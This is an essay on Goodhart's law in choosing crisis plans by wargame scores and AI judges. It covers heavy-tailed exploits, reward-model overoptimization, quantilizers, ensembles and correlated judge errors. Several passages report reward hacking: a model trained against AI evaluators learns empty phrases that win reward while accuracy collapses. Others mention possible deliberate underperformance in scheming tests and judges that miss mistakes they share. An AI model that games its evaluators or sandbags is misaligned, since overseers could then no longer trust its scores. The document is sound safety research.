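A score that omits nothing can still fail to pick out good plans if its errors are sometimes enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They assumed that the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than quality does. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises, the average quality of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans. If the errors instead have very thin tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected plans keeps rising.

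Suppose the true quality of plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the largest exploit in a batch is worth 30 points when the adviser drafts 1,000 plans, and that this value doubles whenever the number of plans quadruples. With a million plans, the largest exploit is worth about 950 points, while the true quality of the best plan has risen only from 32 to 49 points above the typical plan. The top-scoring plan will almost certainly win because of a huge exploit, and its true quality will probably be ordinary.

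Whether more searching helps depends on whether it keeps turning up larger exploits. Suppose one plan in 100 contains an exploit and every exploit is worth 50 points. The winner will nearly always be an exploiting plan, but it will also be one of the best of them. Its true quality therefore rises from about 15 points above the typical plan with 1,000 drafts to about 39 points above with a million. More searching still helps, although the government almost never gets the best plan.

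Most exercises use a closed scale, such as 0 to 100, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded scores prevent the catastrophic result. But if many exploiting plans reach 100, the score doesn't separate the good ones from the bad. Kwa and colleagues also warn that cutting off extreme rewards removes the incentive to care about extreme outcomes, as with a trading program that would ignore huge gains and losses. A blockade exercise has the same fault if it gives 0 both for losing the island and for a nuclear war.

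Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in AI training, which penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that when tails are heavy, a model can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely do something that gets an enormous score. Its average score can rise without limit while the measured change in its behaviour shrinks towards zero.

A test for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which score text to train language models, found that the scores mostly looked close to a bell curve. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on strings that a language model would almost never produce. This is mild evidence against catastrophe for reward models of that size and period. The work did not include a comparable measurement of wargame umpires, who may well fail differently.

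Thin-tailed errors are not enough if their size depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that scores very good and very bad cases exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. As the required score rises, the cases that reach it come almost entirely from the middling group. An umpire panel could behave like this if it immediately recognised outstanding and hopeless plans but guessed about the rest.

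In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. If both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, stronger selection still raises true quality. The standard regression formula shows how this can fail when error varies more. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 and error one of 15, and their correlation is −0.8 because reckless plans are worse in reality and more overrated. True quality then falls by about 0.24 points, on average, for each extra point of exercise score.

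Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors occur where quality is lowest, so selection drives quality to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls this the strong form of the law, in which further optimisation is harmful and not merely useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal as a possible remedy, but leave the details to future work.

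### Why more exercises stop helping

Combining exercises reduces only the error private to each one, so if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, at least 30 percent of the error variance remains however many are combined. The table gives the resulting limits on the expected Goodhart effect, in standard deviations of one exercise's error (σ).

| Exercises (correlation 0.3) | Limit with 1,000 plans | Limit with 1,000,000 plans |
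|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7σ | 5.3σ |
| 10 | 2.3σ | 3.2σ |
| 100 | 2.1σ | 2.9σ |
| Infinitely many | 2.0σ | 2.9σ |

Ten exercises provide most of the benefit. Even infinitely many exercises leave a limit of about 2.0σ when the adviser searches 1,000 plans, and the limit grows without bound as the adviser searches more. With a million plans, the limit for infinitely many exercises is higher than the limit for ten exercises with 1,000 plans.

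The expected loss is again smaller than the limit. If true quality and a single exercise's error have the same variance, the plan that scores best across infinitely many exercises has an expected Goodhart effect of 0.9σ when chosen from 1,000 plans and 1.3σ when chosen from a million. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the chosen plan's true quality still rises as more plans are searched.

Averaging also increases the proportion of error that is shared. Shared error makes up 30 percent of the error variance in one exercise, 81 percent in the average of ten, and all of it in the average of infinitely many. An adviser that faces many exercises therefore gains little from loopholes found in only one exercise and relatively more from shared ones. If its training leads it towards shared loopholes, the correlation among the plans it proposes will exceed the 0.3 that testers measured on ordinary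 plans, and a shared exploit with a heavy tail would be even worse.

### Very capable advisers

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed score that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they value.

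In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from competence. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a change accepted, so it would do little harm. A highly capable agent could change how the grid operates to improve its score, which counts power cuts and the results of periodic simulation tests. They also prove that an agent with an intermediate level of capability produces valuable results.

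An exercise score often depends mainly on outcomes, as their argument requires, but other conditions of the argument fit exercises less well. Their agent knows the real environment and acts in it directly, whereas an adviser that has learned from exercises may know mostly the exercises. Its exploits may fail in a real war. Midweek convoys would lose ships that the exercise did not count, but they would not produce an extreme outcome that scored well. Umpires can also object to an action itself, whatever its simulated result, and organisers can change the score. These differences weaken the argument as applied to today's exercises, but they would matter less if the adviser understood the real situation well and the government followed its advice without much review.

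### When a shared feature does no harm

Defenders of exercises can accept that all exercises share defects but deny that the defects must ruin the result. An omission, such as the risk of a wider war, affects which plan is chosen only if some plans benefit from it more than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof likewise depends on the system giving up some of the omitted attribute to gain some of the scored one. Thomas and Kwa's forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* distinguishes this kind of trade-off from its own result, which concerns errors that are independent of quality. A tester who has ruled out one of these problems may still face the other.

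Some of these features also exist in real crises. Governments run out of fuel, and many review a crisis at regular meetings. A plan to act between turns exploits the exercise's weekly schedule, but it may work just as well at sea if the blockading navy's leaders meet once a week. Real plans have to persuade sceptical admirals and ministers, so part of the advantage of convincing the umpires would carry over to a real crisis. Whether such a feature is an exploit depends on how closely the exercise's version matches the real one.

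Rubel also thinks that too much detail can hide the relationships a game is meant to show, and that this is at least as damaging as omitting something significant. Cohen adds that professional designers usually care more about how a game unfolded than how it ended. An analyst who reads the record of the winning blockade plan might notice that it emptied the fuel reserve in week 20.

The government can check directly whether the winner relies on features that people have already listed. It can extend the game to week 40, let the opponent attack the gas terminal, or ask shipping companies whether their crews would sail. Defects that nobody has listed are harder to find. The RSAS rule about night flying stayed in the model for years while other parts were updated, and it was discovered only because the air commanders in one game did not believe their results.

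## The case for limiting the search instead of perfecting the exercise

An undiscovered defect in an exercise does little damage if nobody uses the exercise's scores to choose plans. Some critics therefore want to restrict which decisions can be based on exercise results. Others would let scores influence the choice of plan, but only to a limited degree. Both restrictions are meant to limit the damage from exploits that nobody has identified.

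### Using exercises to find faults

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames that rely on language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. In these games, models play the sides, write scenario branches, adjudicate ambiguous moves or summarise the lessons. A model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin holds that the proper use of such games today is to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions.

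Matlin names five failure modes. In the blockade example, they might look like this:

- *Decision laundering*: a minister who already wants air strikes presents them as the finding of a game.
- *Adjudication opacity*: an AI umpire rules that a convoy got through, and nobody can work out why.
- *Role collapse*: the model playing the blockading navy stops behaving like an adversary and starts helping to solve the island's problem.
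- *Escalation-through-adjudication*: the umpire treats a warning shot as a sinking, so a ruling starts a war that neither side chose.
- *Failure of strategic imagination*: no AI player thinks of sabotaging the gas terminal.

Stress-testing is less exposed to gaming than certification because an exploit, by definition, raises a plan's score. An exploit can therefore explain why a plan succeeded in an exercise, but not why it failed. A failure could still come from a mistake in the exercise, so the testers have to check it. They often can, because failures are usually specific. If the island loses power when saboteurs damage the gas terminal, the government can ask the terminal's engineers how long repairs would take.

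A success is harder to check. If an adviser gets through 100 independent exercises without a disaster, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its disaster rate in exercises of that kind is below about 3 percent. The figure doesn't apply to a real blockade, which may differ from all 100 exercises in the same way.

The US Army War College has tried something closer to certification. In a pilot called MilBench, it gave commercial AI models its oral comprehensive examination, and no faculty member failed any of them. The college's account of the pilot also cites a proposal by A. Blair Wilcox and C. Anthony Pfaff to use wargames in officer education as a "stress test" for generative AI. The examination shows that the models can discuss strategy to the examiners' satisfaction, whereas the purpose of a stress test would be to find the crises in which their advice fails.

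Panda and Reddie (2026), in War on the Rocks, call it a category error to use games to search for the best strategy, because they regard wargaming as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions. On this view, a record of how and why players decided matters much more than whether they won. A government testing an AI adviser can likewise give more weight to the reasons for a plan than to its score. A score of 80 gives the government nothing to check, but if the plan depends on a neighbouring country opening its ports within a week, a diplomat can ask that country whether it would. Reasons can be gamed too, however, because an adviser will learn to write convincing ones if the government selects plans on that basis.

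### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Exercise results can be part of that evidence, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates why they are unlikely to be enough. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that a model lacked abilities it would need for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, or arguments that the safety case was inadequate. In one, they pointed out that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that nothing proved the model had not deliberately underperformed. They concluded that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment.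 The same objection applies to wargames, which are also behavioural tests.

Testers can still support narrower claims. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) extracted 240 testing practices from the literature and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that those practices rely on. Where AI agents cast doubt on an assumption, the study specifies claims for which testers could gather evidence. In the blockade, exercises might support the claim that the adviser rarely recommends firing first in scenarios like those tested, but they would not show that the government can safely follow its advice.

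In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes a way to record such limited findings, though it is meant for company boards reviewing AI strategies, not for wargames. A red team lists the assumptions a strategy depends on and grades the evidence for each as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. For the convoy plan, the number of available ships might be documented, while the willingness of crews to sail might only be asserted. Janssen warns that the grades are not probabilities of success and that a red-team finding does not establish safety. Nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

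An exercise meant only to find faults ends up selecting plans if the adviser can keep revising and resubmitting rejected ones. Suppose each test catches 80 percent of exploits, and each version of a plan contains a new exploit. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Exercises restricted to finding faults therefore also need a limit on resubmissions.

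### When more search starts to do harm

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as a search for high scores intensifies. They used the scores of one large "gold" reward model as an observable stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgments, and then selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. As the search intensified, the gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

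They measured the strength of the search by how far it changed the distribution of the language model's answers. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For choosing the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from its value before any selection, fitted one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its scores:

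best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much a light search helps, and β describes how quickly the benefit fades. Each method has its own values for both. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) under the best-of-n formula and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under the reinforcement learning formula. Larger reward models generally had smaller values of β, so they allowed more search before quality fell.

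The table applies the best-of-n formula to two imaginary sets of blockade exercises. Both have α = 10, but β is 2 for the better set and 3 for the worse one.

| Plans tried | Quality gained, better exercises | Quality gained, worse exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2 | −2.6 |

With the better exercises, the quality of the best-scoring plan peaks at about 1,400 plans and then falls slowly. With the worse ones, it peaks at about 43 plans, and the best-scoring plan out of a million is worse than a typical draft. A real government wouldn't know when to stop, because it would see only the exercise score, not the quality figures in this table, and the score rises in both cases.

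These experiments date from 2022 and used small models by current standards, but later work found the same pattern in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality again rose and then fell, often starting to fall before the model had gone through its training data once. Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found such declines in many simple simulated environments and devised a stopping rule that provably avoids them. The rule requires the tester to know a limit on how far the score can diverge from the true goal, and it can stop so early that it gives up much of the possible improvement.

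### Drawing at random from the good plans

A quantilizer limits the influence of the score without any need to find the peak. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed it as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. It needs a source of plans that the government already trusts, such as its own experienced staff, and a fraction q. The procedure is:

1. Collect many plans from the trusted source.
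2. Score them all in the exercises.
3. Keep the top fraction q.
4. Choose one of those at random, without regard to its exact score.

Suppose the staff supply 10,000 plans and q is 1 percent, so 100 plans remain after scoring. Suppose also that one of the 10,000 would cause a disaster but gets the top score by exploiting the exercises. A government that takes the top-scoring plan is certain to choose it. The quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

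The general limit follows from the same arithmetic. A random draw from all 10,000 plans would pick any given plan with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Drawing from the top 100 raises that probability to 1 in 100 for plans that make the cut and lowers it to zero for the rest. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was. Expected harm is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times its harm. If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, and harm is never negative, then

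expected harm of the chosen plan ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a plan from the source.

The calculation uses no information about which plans are harmful or why they score well, so the limit covers exploits that nobody has discovered. The limit also holds if the exercise score is completely wrong. If staff plans lead to disaster once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent does so at most once in 1,000 times. Collecting ten million plans instead of 10,000 locates the top 1 percent more precisely but leaves the limit unchanged, as long as q and the source of plans stay fixed.

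The cap applies to each plan separately, so even a very rare plan with an enormous score cannot become more than 1/q times as likely. This avoids the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in penalties on the overall change in a model's behaviour.

The weak point of this approach is the source of the plans. If one staff plan in 100 would end in disaster, the limit for q = 1 percent allows a 100 percent chance of disaster, since every plan in the top 1 percent could be one of the bad ones. Few staffs can write 10,000 plans, so an AI model would probably imitate the staff, and the limit would then depend on how often the model produces dangerous plans. An adviser already trained to raise its exercise scores is a poor source, because its drafts already reflect a search for high scores.

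The staff's past record may not apply to the present crisis. The harm a plan does must also not depend on how the government chose it. If the blockading navy knows which kinds of plan score well in the exercises, it can prepare for them and make them more dangerous than they were when the staff wrote them.

The limit is also much more useful for rare disasters than for ordinary scoring errors. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, staff plans are overrated by about 2 points on average, counting underrated plans as zero. A hundred times that is 200 points, which is useless as a limit on a 100-point scale. For errors like these, the limit that grows with √(ln K) is far tighter.

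### How many plans to try

Choosing the best of N plans from a fixed source limits expected harm in a similar way. A plan can win only if it is among the N drafts, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of being drawn once. The best of 100 plans therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1 percent. Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under its limit, but the difference here is small. In the earlier example with a typical error of 5 points, the expected lead in exercise score is 28.0 points for the best of 100 plans and 29.8 points for a random plan from the top 1 percent.

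Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, examined how to choose N. Trying too few drafts risks missing the good plans, but trying too many gives scoring errors more chances to decide the winner. Their guarantees depend on *coverage*, which describes how often the source produces plans as good as those the user hopes for, and on the average squared error of the scores across the source's drafts. Choosing the best of N drafts can multiply that average by at most N, and so the typical error (its square root) by at most √N. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as the average squared error is finite.

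In a simplified version of their calculation, one draft in 20 is excellent, plans score between 0 and 100, and the typical scoring error is 2 points. Compared with an average excellent plan, the government can expect to lose at most the sum of three amounts: 100 times the chance that none of the N drafts is excellent, 2√20 points for errors in the scores of the excellent plans, and 2√N points for the error in the winner's score. Adding drafts reduces the first amount but increases the third.

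| Drafts | Chance of no excellent plan | Limit on expected loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 54 |
| 70 | 3% | 28 |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 37 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 72 |

The guarantee is tightest at about 70 drafts. Beyond that, the source has almost certainly produced an excellent plan already, and further drafts mostly add chances for error. The actual loss may be much smaller than these limits, especially if the errors have thin tails.

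Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and they offer a replacement. Their method uses the scores to choose among the drafts, but it chooses partly at random and limits how far any plan's probability can rise. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of drafts grows, and they prove that this guarantee is essentially the best possible given the same information. However, testers need to know roughly how large the scoring errors are to set the method correctly.

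That requirement makes these bounds hard to verify. To estimate the typical error, testers would have to compare scores with true quality on ordinary drafts from the source, but they would not have to anticipate every strange plan a long search might find. A government can use quantilizers with even less information, if it knows how often its staff's plans end in disaster. Historical records of real operations may give a rough estimate of that rate, but disasters that occur once in 100,000 plans are too rare to appear in them.

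### What a limited search gives up

A cap makes the advice worse when the exercises are good. The table compares the best of a million plans with a random plan from the top 1 percent. The first row uses the earlier bell-curve example with a typical error of 5 points, and the second uses the earlier example of heavy-tailed exploits that grow with the search.

| Kind of error | True quality, best of a million | True quality, random from top 1% |
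|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 43.5 | 24 |
| Heavy-tailed exploits | less than 1 | about 23 |

Both columns show points above the typical plan. The cap gives up almost half of the available improvement if the errors are well behaved, but preserves nearly all of it if they are not. A government that doesn't know which kind of error it faces might reasonably accept the cap as insurance, especially if it can already write a tolerable plan.

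Limiting the search gives up more when the staff rarely produce the kind of plan the government needs. An AI adviser may be most valuable when it proposes something the staff would never have considered. If the staff would write a brilliant plan once in ten million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent will choose it at most once in 100,000. Lowering q to find unusual plans loosens the limit on harm by the same factor, because the procedure doesn't distinguish unusually good plans from unusually good exploits. The government could instead treat the unusual plan as a proposal and have people judge it on its merits, which returns the exercise to the role Matlin recommends.

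### Officials who choose by results

A rule that exercises may only find faults, or that a lottery must make the final choice, is useful only if officials keep to it. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) gives reasons to doubt that they will. Sponsors too often want a wargame to support an answer they already have. Senior people try to change the design, sometimes during play, and Downes-Martin recalls a retired three-star officer who seriously damaged a game's results this way. Military sponsors also change posts every year or two, so many want usable results quickly.

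Even conscientious officials would find the restrictions hard to follow. A minister given ten plans, each with a list of faults, will probably prefer the plan with the shortest list, which turns the number of faults into an exercise score. A minister who dislikes the plan a quantilizer has drawn may ask for another draw, and picking a favourite from ten draws makes the limit on harm ten times as large. After a failure, the government would also find it hard to explain to the public why it had drawn lots when a higher-scoring plan was available.

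Organisational rules can make such evasions harder. Downes-Martin recommends funding the game director's organisation from outside the sponsor's control and recording in the game report who ordered each change and what effect it had. Janssen would bar the owner of a strategy from narrowing the red team's scope, and would let managers correct factual errors but not soften the findings. For a quantilizer, the government could fix q and the number of draws in advance and have an outside body make them. An official could still ignore the result, but the record would show that the plan no longer had the limit's protection.

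### Many small searches

Capping each search does not cap the total amount of searching. If 20 agencies each choose the best of 100 plans and the government then picks the highest-scoring of the 20 winners, it has chosen the best of 2,000. The same problem affects quantilizers. If each agency draws one plan at random from its top 1 percent and the government takes the highest-scoring of the 20, a dangerous plan can be up to 2,000 times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw from the original source of plans.

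The risks also add up even if nobody compares the winners. Suppose 20 allied governments use separate quantilizers for separate crises, and each faces a disaster risk of at most 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one disaster can reach about 2 percent. The risk can grow faster when an adviser makes a series of choices within one crisis. If a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and the adviser quantilizes each one separately at 1 percent, the probability of that sequence can rise by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. Choosing a complete plan in a single draw limits the factor to 100.

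A shared register of exercise runs would let governments count the plans they had tried and set a joint limit. But much of the search may happen before any government sees the adviser. If a developer trains 50 versions of a system on published wargames and sells the one with the best results, it has already searched against those games before the buyer's limit of 100 plans applies.

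## How many independent judgments an ensemble really contains

The dispute over varied exercises depends heavily on how strongly errors correlate across exercises. The most detailed measurements come from ensembles of reward models and panels of AI judges. These often score answers to questions with known answers, so researchers can count the errors.

### The effective number

The *effective number* of judgments in an ensemble is the number of fully independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. For J judges with equally large errors and an average correlation ρ, it follows from the variance formula for an average score:

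effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. The effective number equals J if ρ is 0 and falls to 1 if ρ is 1. Adding judges moves it toward 1/ρ but never past it. The table applies the formula to ten exercises and gives the limit on the expected Goodhart effect in standard deviations of one exercise's error (σ). The last two rows use correlations that researchers measured among AI judges and AI forecasters.

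| Average correlation | Effective number of ten exercises | Ceiling for any number of exercises | Limit with 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 1.2σ |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.6σ |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3σ |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5σ |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.3σ |

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. They hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a vote among the versions' outputs. If the versions failed independently, two of them would rarely fail on the same input.

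Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

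Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the million cases. But on some cases, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, and each on 1 percent of the cases (more than any of them actually did), the chance of eight failing together on even one case would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make the same mistakes, partly because some parts of a problem are harder than others. The students in their study gave surprisingly similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts had been hardest.

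Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a partial replication with a different program did not find independence either. Hatton later showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one.

### Ensembles of reward models

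In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of reward models would prevent the fall in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen under heavy search. They kept the earlier design with its "gold" reward model and trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set some of each model's starting values and the order of its training examples. In some runs they also made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

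They combined the five scores in three ways: the plain average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used each combined score to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Quality never began to fall under the lowest score or the penalised average, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. When they trained a language model on the scores, the two more cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour prevented it.

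For the blockade, applying the lowest-score rule would mean rating each plan by the exercise in which it did worst. The result is good evidence that cautious scoring works against private error. It is weaker evidence about the shared error that worries critics, because the gold model defined true quality, so if it gave high scores to pointless lists, those lists counted as quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common, using preference data from human raters for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models, training each from scratch on general text, and then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but they differed much more on the answers that one of them had picked as best. Reward models built from a different pretrained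 model rated those answers much lower, while those built from the same one partly repeated the overestimate.

Ensembles also performed better when their reward models had different pretraining. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the summaries each ensemble picked with the language model's ordinary output. The picked summaries won 90 percent of comparisons for five reward models with different pretraining, 87.3 percent for five with the same pretraining, and 85.3 percent for a single reward model.

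Even so, some exploits worked on every member of the more varied ensembles. Training a language model for helpfulness turned about half of its answers into lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length and the amount of text they copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for errors.

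Eisenstein and colleagues think an ensemble's members all extrapolate in the same way when text is far from their training data. Wargame umpires could do the same. Ten umpires might judge ordinary convoy plans well but all be too generous to a kind of plan that none of them has seen.

Later work has not removed the problem. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) still lists shared bias as a weakness of ensembles, and proposes training several specialised components and merging them into one reward model. In the paper's tests, this kept the gold score well above what an ordinary reward model achieved, but the score still declined after its peak.

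### Training against a panel

A long training run gives a model more time to find whatever its judges have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. An AI evaluator read each solution and considered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability the evaluator gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching that of a model trained on the true answers.

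With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with four models from different developers and averaged their verdicts. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed. When the evaluators had the true answers to just 1 percent of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

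All four evaluators were small, and one of them was the model in training, so stronger and more independent judges might have taken longer to game. But the model learned what its evaluators had in common from their average score alone, and an adviser that trains for a long time against the average of ten exercises receives the same kind of signal.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of independent judges directly, using nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five judges provided 90 percent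 of that.

The panel's majority was right on 72 percent of the items. In a simulation, a panel of nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses was right on about 94 percent. The nine real judges were all wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time.

Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.9, partly because the best judges made errors on the same hard items. The three most similar pairs of judges came from different developers. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.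 The fact that some items are hard for every judge explained at most about a third of the gap.

The best single judge matched the panel in the main test and beat it on three other sets of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

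A government could not just use the best judge, however, because it would need correct answers to identify that judge. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right on about 67.5 percent of the items. A tester picking one judge blindly would have done better with the panel.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

More capable AI judges may be less independent of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found in data on more than 350 models that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company also made more similar mistakes. In one set of 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Some of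 this agreement may reflect the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Its measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement their accuracy alone would produce, and divides the result by the largest possible excess. The paper compared only models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

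They also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. One judge from the Qwen family of models rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. An AI adjudicator in an exercise could therefore overrate an adviser built on a similar model, because it would not notice the mistakes they share.

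Forecasting is closer to strategic advice than mathematics or grammar is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

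Part of that correlation comes from chance. Spiro counted a forecast's error as its probability minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who both correctly say 50 percent on every question would make identical errors, although neither is biased. But the three models also shared a real bias toward overestimating the chance of "yes". The combined human forecast on the forecasting platform was much more accurate than any model's. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation among human forecasters, a figure from earlier research that may not be directly comparable.

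Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Error correlations may be different among newer models. If models' mistakes have continued to become more similar as accuracy has improved, those correlations will be higher.

### A few judges still beat one

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab chose the best of 32 answers using four reward models from three model families, which were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with one of the four alone, the panel reduced the overstatement of the winning answer by a third for one source of answers and by almost half for another. The quality lost by missing the best answer fell much less, by 10 and 16 percent. If ten exercises were equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones, the limit on the expected Goodhart effect for 1,000 plans would still fall from 3.7σ to 3.0σ.

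The four judges may have been more independent than this. Another reward model served as the measure of true quality, and Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in such a measure looks exactly like error that all the judges share. Anyone who measures exercises against one imperfect estimate of true quality will have the same problem.

In their audit on mathematics problems with known answers, where five judges beat single ones, Afrin and Shihab also picked the best single judge in advance, using separate problems, as a real tester would have to. That judge chose a correct answer on 7.5 percent of the test problems, compared with 10 percent for the plain average of all five, a difference that could be due to chance. The single judge also overstated the quality of its choices clearly more than the average did. So the advantage Kohli found for the best single judge may be hard to obtain in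 practice.

### Do exercises share more error than AI judges?

Exercises can differ from one another far more than reward models do. Coste and colleagues' ensemble is like one blockade game played five times with different dice, while Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models are more like five design teams from the same school. A government could combine exercises as different as a naval wargame, an insurer's model of shipping losses and a seminar of diplomats. The insurer's model might ignore politics while the diplomats guess badly at how many ships would sink, so their errors would be unlikely to coincide.

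Human judges may also be more independent than AI ones. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the questions, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. However, this estimate overstates human independence because the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 annotators had said, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

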